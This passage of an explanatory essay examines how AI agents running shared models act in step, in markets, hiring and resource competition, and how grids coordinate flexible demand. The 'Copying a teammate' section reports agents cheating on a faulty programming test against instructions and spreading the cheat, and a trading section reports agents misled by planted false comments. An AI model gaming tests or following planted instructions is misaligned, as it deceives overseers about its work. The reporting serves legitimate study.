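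As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same, so the variance approaches *r*σ², and adding more agents cannot reduce it below that. The table shows the typical swing (standard deviation) of the average as a percentage of one agent's swing.

| Correlation | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 71% |
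| 1 | 100% | 100% |

A correlation of 0.01 between two agents would be almost impossible to notice, but when every pair among 10,000 agents has it, their combined swing is ten times as large as it would be if they acted independently.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, divide the correlation between agents into one part from their shared model and another from their common surroundings. Suppose that 30 percent of an agent's variance comes from its model's habits, 20 percent from news that every agent reads and 50 percent from its owner's private data. Two agents have a correlation of 0.5 if they use the same model and 0.2 if they use different ones. If owners spread their agents evenly over ten models instead of using one, the average correlation is 0.23, and the joint swing falls from 71 to 48 percent of a single agent's swing. Adding more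 models would hardly reduce it further, because all the agents still read the same news.

### Different models, same mistakes

This calculation assumes that each model has its own tendencies. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so researchers look at questions that both get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent. For 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

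Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, but accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Shared mistakes limit the value of asking several models. In a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Confidence may not reveal these errors. In a small sample of 46 questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence.

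Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than random guessers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, raise a similar objection to research on open-ended writing that compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Much of the similarity that research found came from answering the same prompt, though some remained under a stricter comparison. The objection matters less for herding than for whether models think alike, because if a question leads most agents to the same answer, they will act together whatever the reason.

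### How a better tool can make its users worse off

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers use the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that it can harm the group even when the algorithm is more accurate than what each member used before. In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate tool available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

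Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the tool's ranking does so 60 percent of the time. Each pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the firm and 0.46 for the tool. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | The other firm ranks for itself | The other firm uses the tool |
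|---|---|---|
| **Ranking for itself** | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| **Using the tool** | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the tool, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, they get 61.8, compared with 62.1 when neither does. The firm that hires second has to take the next name on the same list, so any mistake in the list affects it too. With its own ranking, it would assess the remaining candidates afresh.

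The loss here is small, and both firms gain if the tool improves slightly, to putting the best candidate first more than about 60.5 percent of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem shows that, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, some more accurate tool leaves both firms worse off. The theorem assumes that an independent second look is worth more than the next name on the same list, and that a firm benefits from a less accurate competitor. It does not show that real tools fall in the range of accuracy where both firms lose.

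Later researchers are less worried about hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related model and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. Another concern is that every employer could reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if the rankings had been random and independent. But some of these may have been unsuitable applicants whom careful human recruiters would also have rejected. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture raises the risk of such exclusion.

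### Language models as traders

Traders change the price they respond to, a feedback loop that the hiring model lacks. Ross and colleagues first asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 scenarios. They removed the part of each response that followed the gap between the price and the asset's true value, since such trades push the price toward that value. What remained was still correlated across models, and more strongly between models that score well on general tests. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference.

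For a single model, this remaining part had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over more models could not bring it below 0.010, which by the formula above means a correlation of almost 0.5. Agents in real use may be less correlated. The scenarios also varied price trends and analysts' views, so the correlation includes sensible common reactions to these. The researchers also averaged five answers per model and scenario, which removes some of the randomness of single decisions. Seven models are a small sample for establishing a trend with capability.

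Ross and colleagues then simulated a market. They replaced traders who bought and sold at random with copies of one language model, and the price stayed closer to the true value as the share of language models grew. In a market of such copies, the gap $g$ between price and true value roughly follows

$$g_{t+1} = (1-\delta\lambda)\,g_t$$

where *λ* is the number of units each agent buys for every dollar the price is too low, and *δ* is the price change in dollars when the agents buy one unit each. This is the rule for the adjustable battery fleet in the first section, with *k* = *δλ*. The three models tested had a *λ* between about 1.15 and 1.51. With a *λ* of 1.5, the price overshoots if *δ* is above 0.67, and the swings grow if it is above 1.33. Identical reactions therefore help in a market with many other buyers and sellers, where *δ* is small, and can destabilize a thin one.

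They also depend on good information. In another run, every agent received eight false comments per round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of the true value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent when the comments were neutral. The false comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the run partly tested whether the agents would follow a bad instruction. It also had no human traders for comparison.

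Similar agents can also produce calm markets. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in an experiment in which people usually create price bubbles. The models' strategies varied less than people's, and large bubbles did not reliably appear. *Machine Spirits* (2026) cautions that such results may come from testing too few kinds of agents, and reports that different language models trade in very different ways.

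### Agents that do not follow the crowd

Language models may also be less prone to imitation than people. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader sees the price, the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time.

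Depending on the version, four language models followed their own signal in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. The models made the same trade regardless of their signal in 0 to 9 percent of decisions, compared with about 20 percent for the professionals.

The models' written explanations suggest that they rarely followed other traders because they paid little attention to them. In nearly two thirds of decisions, they valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and at 30 after a bad one, without considering what the earlier trades revealed. Many of them therefore made the same calculation, which led to different trades because the traders received different signals. If all of them had read the same news, it would have led to the same trade. Hansen and Lee's results are encouraging about imitation, but their experiment did not test synchronization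 by a shared signal, and they explicitly leave monoculture aside.

One variation shows how a quirk in one model could affect all its users. When red stood for good news and green for bad news, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the wrong trade every time. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected.

Companies may also train their agents to follow the crowd when this is profitable. In one version of Hansen and Lee's experiment, the models never herded until they were told when herding would be profitable, and then they herded in 47 percent of decisions. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress.

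### Competing for the same resource

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested agents that share a limited resource, such as power or computing capacity. In each round, four agents decided separately whether to request one unit, but only two were available. All four agents saw how many had made requests in recent rounds. If they had decided by tossing coins, they would have overloaded the resource 31 percent of the time. Smaller language models overloaded it 54 percent of the time, and larger ones 72.5 percent.

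Mori and Johnson suggest that the larger models synchronize because they reason more alike. The overload rate alone cannot show this, because four agents that each independently made a request 74 percent of the time would produce the same rate. The runs also differed in their prompts and amount of randomness, so model size may not be the cause.

Prompts strongly affected how often agents overloaded the resource. With three agents and one unit, agents told to be cautious overloaded it 25 percent of the time, and agents told to be optimistic did so 89 percent of the time. The optimistic agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round, but nearly all of them asked nearly every time. The correlation formula does not detect this crowding because it measures only swings around the average, and here the average was too high.

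Mixing different models does not always help. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven very small language models compete for a resource. When fewer than about half of them could use it at once, mixed groups overloaded it more often than agents that chose at random. With more capacity, mixed groups that learned from experience almost never overloaded it. But the random agents' odds were set to suit the capacity, which the language models did not know. Identical models that learned from experience also did worst when capacity was scarce, so the results are weak evidence against diversity.

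### Copying a teammate

Agents can also make the same choice by copying one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Among agents running on one OpenAI model, 7 percent of those working alone cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

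Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. This is contagion between neighbours rather than a response to a shared signal.

The experiments also contain a shared signal, a sentence in the teams' instructions telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In teams, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and so they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced this to the shared sentence. Among single agents that received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Hiding the agents from one another would not have prevented this cheating, as with the island's batteries.

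Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. A team with models from several developers would have acted less uniformly in this situation, although Ross and colleagues found no clear benefit from mixing models from different companies in their trading scenarios.

### How much prompts, data and randomness help

Language models have a *temperature* setting that controls how randomly they choose their words, but more varied wording does not necessarily mean more varied decisions. Changing the temperature had little effect on trades in Hansen and Lee's experiment. Mori and Johnson found that randomizing the decision itself, by reversing 15 percent of choices at random, worked better.

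Such reversals would reduce synchronization only partly. If identical agents would otherwise all choose the same option, and both options are equally common over time, reversing 15 percent of choices lowers the correlation between two agents' choices from 1 to 0.49. A large group would still swing 70 percent as far as before, and 15 percent of the agents would act against their own judgement.

The effect of different prompts depends on their content. Hansen and Lee told some agents to act as professional traders and others as typical humans driven partly by greed and fear, but both groups traded in much the same way. Mori and Johnson's prompts had more effect, probably because they specified the agents' preferences more directly, such as staying home when in doubt.

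Owners also give their agents different data, goals and budgets, but most of these experiments leave out those differences. In Ross and colleagues' market, all the agents started with the same cash and shares, so they reached their limits at similar times whichever model they used. Real investors hold different portfolios, which should make their agents act less alike. But nobody has yet published a measurement of how strongly AI agents' trades are correlated in real markets.

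### Warnings from financial authorities

Regulators and central banks have so far described correlated AI trading as a possibility. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that the "potential future use" of more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike in a crisis. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which advises the G20 countries, also identified market correlations as a vulnerability in 2024.

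Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a parliamentary committee in April 2026 that financial firms did not yet appear to use generative or agentic AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risks could grow quickly (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). In a June speech, she said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that if agents responded similarly to the same triggers, they "could amplify volatility in stress" (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, calls correlated trading signals and simultaneous sales "mechanistically plausible".

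The Bank of England is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, to study the problem in simulations. In BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language models will manage portfolios in an artificial market. One of its aims is to find out what makes their behaviour correlated and whether this amplifies shocks. Researchers can vary the models and the information separately in such tests, which is much harder in real markets.

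## Designing signals that do not make responses pile up

A public forecast of crowding can turn out wrong because people believe it. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, explained this with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Every week, 100 people decide separately whether to go, and they enjoy the evening only if fewer than 60 come. All 100 go if they all expect a quiet evening, and nobody goes if they all expect a crowd.

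Arthur then simulated 100 people who make their own forecasts. Each had a random selection of simple rules, such as "as many as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and acted on the rule that had been most accurate so far. Attendance changed from week to week but averaged 60. This worked because their rules differed. If all 100 had the same rules, they would act on the same forecast, and the bar would be either full or empty every week.

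A public forecast can be accurate if people differ in how much crowding they tolerate. Suppose 100 people have limits spread evenly from 40 to 80 visitors. If the bar announces 50, the 75 people with higher limits come. If it announces 57, about 57 come. But the bar has to know people's limits to find this number. If it simply announces last week's attendance, attendance goes from 50 to 75, then to 12 or 13, then to 100, and then alternates between empty and full. A wrong estimate of the limits also causes large errors. If everyone tolerates ten more visitors than the bar assumes, about 82 people come when it forecasts 57.

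### Drivers who follow the same traffic report

Suppose 1,000 drivers leave a suburb every ten minutes and can take either of two roads to the city. Each road takes 15 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 50 drivers who choose it in the same ten minutes. If the drivers split evenly, both roads take 25 minutes.

Now 600 of the drivers follow a navigation app, which recommends the road that was faster ten minutes ago. The other 400 split evenly. The recommended road gets 800 drivers and takes 31 minutes, while the other takes 19. After the next report, the app sends its users to the other road, which then becomes the slow one. The app's users always spend 31 minutes driving, and drivers who ignore it spend 25 on average. If only 200 drivers used the app, the two roads would take 27 and 23 minutes. With an older report, more drivers would take the same road before the app changed its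 advice.

The app's designers could change the signal by including the effect of the advice in the forecast. They could change the timing of the response, so that users do not all switch roads at once. Or they could replace the users' response rule and assign each user a road. Engineers have tried all three approaches on electricity grids. (Ramp limits and trading pauses only slow or interrupt a response that has already begun.)

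### Peak warnings for large power users

Large power users in Texas face a version of the bar problem. The grid operator, ERCOT, divides the cost of the transmission network according to how much power each consumer draws at the four monthly demand peaks from June to September. In 2023 the charge came to about 67,000 dollars per megawatt-hour at the peak, so data centres and crypto miners have a strong reason to shut down when they expect a peak, and specialized firms sell them warnings. But if enough consumers shut down at the predicted time, the peak moves to another time.

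*Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates such warnings with data from ERCOT's 2023 peak day and 5,000 MW of flexible demand. Each warning ranks the eight intervals most likely to be the peak. Every consumer shuts down completely in the top two, and halves its demand in the third and in three chosen at random from the other five. It makes up the lost consumption when electricity is cheapest, but cannot draw more than 20 percent above its average.

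A naive forecaster ranks the intervals by the demand expected before anyone reacts. Its warning lowers the original peak but creates new ones nearby. A forecaster that sends a *response-aware signal* first calculates what demand would be if everyone followed the naive warning, then warns of the peaks that would remain.

The response-aware warning is based on the assumption that consumers follow the naive one, which would be wrong if everyone followed the response-aware warning. That is probably why the peak fell most when some consumers followed each warning. A forecaster could instead repeat the calculation until the warning and the response agree, as with the bar's forecast of 57, but such a warning may not exist if all the consumers react alike.

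In other runs, the consumers responded to one another's demand instead of a warning. When each reacted to the others' most recent demand, the peak fell by 2.15 percent on average. When each reacted to the average of the others' past demand, it fell by 5.53 percent. If consumers had little room to raise their demand at other times, reacting to the most recent demand increased the peak by up to 1.08 percent, while reacting to the average still reduced it by 4.91 percent.

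Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that grid operators publish a smoothed probability of a peak. Smoothing lowers the loop gain because each new report changes consumers' behaviour less. But a smoothed signal would also be slow to show a real change, such as the failure of a power plant.

These simulations use one day's data and identical consumers, and they assume the forecaster knows exactly how those consumers respond. A real forecaster would have to estimate how its competitors' customers react. Lower peaks also don't benefit everyone, because a data centre that avoids the charge leaves a larger share of the network's cost to households, which cannot stop using power as easily.

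### When the forecast of other demand is wrong

Uncertainty about others' demand can reverse the benefit of a peak charge. *Playing with Peaks* (Shah and Marden, 2025) compares the Texan charge with one based only on a consumer's own highest demand, whenever it occurs, as in California. In the paper's example, two consumers each need 6 units of electricity and can divide them between two periods. Other demand is 12 units in one period and zero in the other.

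The Texan charge works better if the consumers know which period is busy. Both consumers then use only the empty period, and the peak is 12. Under the other charge, each consumer uses 3 units in each period to keep its own maximum low, so the peak is 18.

Suppose the first period has a 60 percent chance of being busy and the second has a 40 percent chance. Under the Texan charge, both consumers still put all their demand in the second period because it is less likely to be the peak. If the second period turns out to be busy, the peak is 24.

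Shah and Marden propose a progressive charge, which rises faster than demand at the peak. If the charge rises with the square of demand, each consumer puts 2.4 units in the first period and 3.6 in the second.

| Charge depends on | Peak if the first period is busy | Peak if the second period is busy | Average peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own highest demand | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Demand at the system's peak | 12 | 24 | 16.8 |
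| Square of demand at the system's peak | 16.8 | 19.2 | 17.8 |

Shah and Marden compare the charges by their highest possible peak. The Texan charge is the worst of the three by that measure, but it has the lowest average peak in this example. The highest possible peak matters more for equipment that a single overload could damage, while the average matters more for the ordinary cost of running the grid. Shah and Marden's proof that the progressive charge does at least as well as the Texan one under uncertainty covers only certain probability distributions, though the result also held in their simulations of others.

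### Negotiating a price before anyone charges

A utility does not have to predict how electric cars will respond to a price if it can ask them in advance. Gan, Topcu and Low, in *Optimal Decentralized Protocol for Electric Vehicle Charging*, describe a negotiation that spreads charging over the night-time valley in demand:

1. The utility forecasts all other demand for each hour of the next day and sends this to the cars as a price. Hours with high demand are expensive.
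2. Each car works out the cheapest charging plan that meets its deadline. It adds a penalty for changing its previous plan, which grows with the square of the change.
3. The cars send their plans to the utility, which adds them to the other demand and sends out the total as the new price.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until the plans stop changing. The cars then carry them out.

The penalty is essential. Suppose ten cars each need 10 kWh and can charge in either of two hours, with other demand at 100 kW in the first and 60 kW in the second. The table shows total demand in each hour after each round.

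| Round | Without the penalty (kW) | With the penalty (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cars make plans | 100 and 60 | 100 and 60 |
| 1 | 100 and 160 | 130 and 130 |
| 2 | 200 and 60 | 130 and 130 |
| 3 | 100 and 160 | 130 and 130 |

Without the penalty, all ten cars choose the cheaper hour, so that hour becomes the more expensive one in the next round. With the penalty, each car plans to charge 3 kWh in the first hour and 7 kWh in the second.

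Gan and colleagues make the penalty proportional to the number of cars. With ten cars, each makes a tenth of the change that would level demand, so together they make the full change. When cars have different needs, their plans may take a few rounds to settle. To prove that the plans do settle, Gan and colleagues track the sum of the squared demand in each hour. Squaring gives the highest hours the most weight, so a flatter profile has a smaller sum. They show that the sum falls in every round until no car changes its plan, and that demand is then as flat as the cars' deadlines and chargers allow.

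A penalty that is too small for the number of cars makes them overshoot. Under the rule for the adjustable fleet in the first section, a penalty set for 10 cars still works with 15, although the plans swing before they settle. With 25 cars, the swings grow until the chargers reach their limits.

Ma, Callaway and Hiskens, in *Decentralized Charging Control of Large Populations of Plug-in Electric Vehicles*, saw such swings when they simulated a summer night in the American Midwest. Their remedy is to penalize each car for deviating from the average plan of all cars. They prove that the plans settle if the penalty is suitable for how steeply the price rises with demand. In the simulation, the plans also settled with a penalty slightly smaller than the proof requires, but not with a much smaller one. They expect the condition to be harder to meet when the grid is close to its capacity, because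 prices then rise very steeply.

Their penalty also keeps the plans of cars with different needs closer together than is ideal. Gan and colleagues tested an earlier version of this method with half the cars due to leave at 6 a.m. and half at 7 p.m. Total demand was flat until about 7 a.m. and then lower, because all the cars had to stay near the same plan. The penalty on changing a plan avoids this problem, since it disappears once the plans stop changing.

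Hirth expects identical home batteries responding to a daily price to jump between hours, as the cars do without a penalty. But the cars send their plans before anyone draws power, so an overshoot only requires another round of calculation. The final price, however, gives them little reason to keep to those plans. In the two-hour example, both hours end up at the same price, so a car could move all its charging to one of them without paying noticeably more. If all ten chose the same hour, demand would again reach 160 or 200 kW. The method therefore depends on the cars charging as planned.

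It also requires all the cars to negotiate at the same time and the utility to predict other demand correctly. *Optimal Charging of Electric Vehicles in Smart Grid* (2012) describes a version that runs during the night, in which the utility keeps updating the level to which the cars should fill the valley in demand. With more cars, the result came closer to the best possible plan but became more sensitive to errors in the estimate of other demand.

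The utility learns when each car plans to charge, which could reveal when its owner is at home. The utility needs only the total to set the next price, so an intermediary could add up the plans and keep the individual ones private. *Scalable Electric Vehicle Charging Protocols* (2015) lists privacy, less communication and less computing as advantages of letting cars make their own plans.

### What a ten-minute random delay can do

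British law requires a simpler remedy, a random delay. Under the UK government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a charger must wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its power. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be adjusted remotely. The rules cover home and workplace chargers sold since 30 June 2022, but not public or rapid ones, according to the UK government's guidance for sellers, *Regulations*.

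In *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), the UK government proposed extending the ten-minute delay to electric heating and home batteries "where there is a risk of herding". Its consultation draft, *The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026*, would apply to these devices from 31 December 2027.

Suppose a million cars with 7 kW chargers are waiting for a cheap rate at midnight. Without the delay, demand jumps by 7,000 MW at once, two and a half times the record British surge after the 1990 football match. With the delay, it rises by about 700 MW a minute. Only 350 MW appears in the first 30 seconds, which gives reserves and power plants much more time to respond.

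The delay does not lower the peak if the cars charge for longer than ten minutes. After ten minutes all of them have started and none has finished, so demand still reaches 7,000 MW. If devices start at random times within a period of length *W* and each runs for a time *L*, the largest share running at once is about *L*/*W*, up to 100 percent.

| Running time of each device | Delay of up to 10 minutes | Delay of up to 30 minutes | Delay of up to 4 hours |
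|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% | 17% | 2% |
| 20 minutes | 100% | 67% | 8% |
| 2 hours | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Randomized retries can relieve a server because each request takes only a moment, but a car often charges for hours. In the winter week of the German feeder study, random start times prevented overloads, but the starts varied by several hours around 6 p.m., and most cars needed less than an hour to recharge.

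If each car needs two hours to charge, spreading start times evenly over four hours would halve the peak and still fit within a six-hour cheap period. But a driver who plugs in late or leaves early might not get a full battery. A perfect schedule could do better, with only a third of the cars charging at any time.

The random delay of up to ten minutes makes the average car start only five minutes late, and the charger needs no forecast, no model of other devices and no data about its owner. Owners can cancel the delay, and it does not apply while a charger provides certain response services to the grid, presumably because these have to act quickly. If the price changes every five minutes, as on the island, random delays make the fleet's response more gradual but also later, so they would not necessarily stop the swings.

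### Assigning quantities instead of sending a price

A coordinator can also tell each device how much to draw and when. On the island, a single price switched on either all the batteries or none, but a coordinator can divide up the available power. If a transformer has 110 kW to spare and 30 cars want to charge, the coordinator can give each car about 3.7 kW, or let ten cars charge at their full 11 kW and then the next ten.

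In the feeder study, the central plan designed to minimize peak load served all the devices without raising the transformer's peak. Hein and colleagues found that, with electric cars but no heat pumps, this plan kept the peak between 30 and 32 percent of the transformer's rating, even when 90 percent of customers had an electric car.

The result depends on the coordinator's goal. The central plan that minimized cost filled the cheap hours up to the transformer's limit. The load went slightly over because the calculation left out losses and reactive power, which does no useful work but still loads the transformer. A lower limit would probably have fixed this, but the plan would then have used less of the cheap electricity.

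Central control also cannot reduce a peak when no flexible devices are available. In a summer week with solar panels on 60 percent of the homes, the power flowing back through the transformer reached 129 percent of its rating. This happened at 11 a.m. on a weekday, when all the cars were away, so none of the strategies could reduce it.

Hein and colleagues gave their coordinator perfect knowledge of a week's prices, car trips and demand for heat. A real coordinator would need each driver's departure times and energy needs, and would have to revise its plan when somebody came home late. In 2011, Gan and colleagues thought central control of all cars would require a prohibitive amount of communication and computing. Computing is now a small obstacle for a single street, since Hein and colleagues planned a week for 60 devices using a standard solver with a two-minute time limit. Getting the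 data may be harder, and Ma and colleagues expect some owners not to want to give up control.

Mistakes have different effects under the two approaches. If a utility underestimates how strongly cars respond to a price, the cars overload the transformer. If a coordinator allocates power to ten cars that turn out to be full, the load is lower than planned and other cars charge more slowly than they could. A coordinator that misjudges a driver's needs can also leave that driver with too little charge in the morning. Drivers who choose when to charge can avoid this more easily.

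Germany combines prices with power limits. Owners of electric cars and heat pumps pay a lower grid fee if they let the grid company reduce their power when the local grid is congested. This requires less data than a complete schedule, and prices still guide the devices the rest of the time. But heat pumps have to catch up after a limit ends, which can create a new peak in demand. Hein and colleagues cite a simulation by Tomaselli and colleagues in which charging storage in advance prevented most overloads. Adding power limits helped little and could make overloads worse because of the heat pumps' catch-up demand.

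## What follows for infrastructures steered by one AI coordinator

Some companies already coordinate as much flexible power as several large power plants produce. The software company Kraken controlled 1.7 GW of load through 270,000 home devices when it published *Building the largest EV VPP in the world* (2025). By December 2025, the home devices provided 2.5 GW, and generators and large batteries added 3.2 GW, according to Kraken's *No coal for Christmas!* (2025). In July 2026, the total was nearly 8 GW across half a million devices, according to Gupte's interview *Moving beyond the grid bottleneck with smart technology* (2026).

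Tesla had installed more than a million Powerwall home batteries by September 2025, with a combined power of 6.7 GW. According to Tesla's *1 Million Powerwalls Installed Worldwide* (2025), a quarter of its customers had joined a *virtual power plant*, a fleet that one operator runs like a single power plant. Lambert reports that more than 600 of the 745 MW in the Californian record of 6 October 2026 came from about 85,000 Powerwall owners.

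North America has about 2,000 virtual power plants totalling 37.5 GW, an average of 19 MW each, according to Heatmap News' *Google Bets Big on Virtual Power Plants With 1 Gigawatt Voltus Deal* (2026). Google will fund 1 GW of new virtual power plants in PJM's region over the next three or four years to help meet its data centres' needs. The operator, Voltus, will pay businesses and households to take part.

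All these fleets serve electricity grids, and coordination across infrastructures is much less advanced. In Abu Dhabi, one centre has scheduled both electricity and water production since 2022, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *EWEC's Load Despatch Centre powering Abu Dhabi's sustainable future*. The emirate also has an AI platform that gives operators a single view of both systems, as Aletihad (2026) reports, but its published uses are monitoring and analysis. In Dubai, AI adjusts individual gas turbines at the joint power and water utility, according to DEWA's *Gas Turbine Intelligent Controller boosts power generation by 29 MW*.

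China Daily's *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* describes a platform that covers several city functions, mostly by monitoring them and sending alerts. UN-Habitat (2026) expects such systems to optimize a city's energy, transport and water together.

No AI system is publicly known to dispatch two infrastructures at once yet. Predictions about such a system are therefore mostly inferred from simple feedback models, fleets that serve a single grid, and one Dutch simulation.

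### Three ways to share a coordinator or a model

The predictions depend on who decides what each device does.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | Each device or company responds to a common signal in its own way | The Dutch balance delta |
| Command | The coordinator tells each device what to do | Tesla's home batteries during an event |
| Copies | Separate controllers run the same model, and nobody coordinates them | Google's two generator controllers in London |

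A real system can combine a broadcast signal with central control. The 200-dollar threshold at which Tesla calls on its Californian batteries is a broadcast signal, but the company's central software platform then directs the batteries. Each battery reports to the platform every few seconds, and the platform sends out "one coordinated dispatch command", according to Tesla's *Virtual Power Plants Worldwide*.

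### Two stable networks that become unstable together

Suppose that a city's car chargers and water pumps both follow a price that a coordinator publishes every five minutes. The price is 50 euros per megawatt-hour if the two networks together drew 200 MW in the last interval, and it is 1 euro higher or lower for every megawatt above or below that. Each network draws 0.6 MW less for every euro the price is above 50, and 0.6 MW more for every euro it is below.

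If the load is 10 MW too high for one interval, the next price is 60 euros. If only the chargers respond, they cut 6 MW. The load is then 6 MW too low, the price falls to 44 euros, and the load is next 3.6 MW too high. The loop gain is 0.6, so the swings fade. The pumps would behave the same way if only they responded.

When both respond, they cut 12 MW together, and the load is 12 MW too low. The next deviation is 14.4 MW. Each network reacts to a price that the other has also moved, so their gains add up:

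$$x_{t+1} = -(g_c + g_p)\,x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the deviation of the total load, and $g_c$ and $g_p$ are the gains of the chargers and the pumps. If each gain is 0.6, the joint gain is 1.2, and every deviation is 20 percent larger than the one before.

An operator that tests the chargers while the pumps run on a fixed schedule will measure a gain of 0.6 and find nothing wrong. Testing only the pumps will give the same result. For *n* networks of equal size, each gain has to be below 1/*n* for the combined system to be stable, so adding a network can make the system unstable even if the existing networks were safe when they joined.

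Different delays can either remove the problem or leave it in place. The table shows the deviation in megawatts.

| Interval | Only chargers respond | Both respond at once | Pumps respond one interval later | Pumps respond two intervals later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | −6.0 | −12.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 14.4 | −2.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | −2.2 | −17.3 | 5.0 | −8.2 |
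| 4 | 1.3 | 20.7 | −1.6 | 8.5 |
| 5 | −0.8 | −24.9 | −2.1 | −7.3 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 29.9 | 2.2 | 9.3 |

If the pumps respond one interval later than the chargers, the swings fade by about 23 percent per interval. When swings grow, the load alternates between too high and too low, so the late pumps cut their load while the chargers raise theirs. If the pumps respond two intervals later, both networks raise and cut their load together again, and the swings grow by about 10 percent per interval. Delaying both networks equally doesn't help either, because it only makes the swings slower. A coordinator that staggers responses therefore has to know how long each network takes to respond.

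A price that accounts for the networks' response works better. Suppose cold weather adds 11 MW of charging demand in every interval. A coordinator that knows how both networks respond can immediately set the price at 55 euros. The networks then cut 6 MW, which leaves the load at 205 MW, exactly the level that corresponds to a price of 55 euros.

The coordinator doesn't need to know the response very precisely. Suppose it works out the extra demand from the last measured load, assuming that the networks cut *â* megawatts per euro when they really cut *a*. An error in the price then changes in each interval by a factor of

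$$\frac{\hat a - a}{1 + \hat a}$$

If the coordinator's estimate leaves out the pumps, *â* is 0.6 and *a* is 1.2. The factor is −0.375, so the price still settles at the right level. In this example any estimate above 0.1 is enough, and an estimate that is too high only makes the price settle more slowly. This tolerance for error depends on the networks responding gradually and within the interval. The problem would be harder with devices that all switch at one threshold, like the island's batteries.

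### A price that balances the country and overloads a street

Two networks can also need opposite responses from the same devices. In the closest studied case, the Dutch imbalance price rewards companies for helping TenneT, the national grid operator, but the machines that respond are connected to local grids. TenneT and the local operators recorded many unexpected peaks at substations from mid-2023 to early 2024, lasting from a quarter of an hour to several hours. Companies' reactions to the price are one of several possible causes.

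*A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing* (Nguyen, Van Der Holst and colleagues, 2025) simulates this cause using a real grid behind a substation in the north of the country. In the simulation, companies manage groups of 100 electric cars, which can charge at home but cannot send power back. Each company buys electricity for its cars a day ahead. Every quarter-hour, it compares the actual imbalance price with its forecasts for the rest of the day and decides whether to depart from its schedule.

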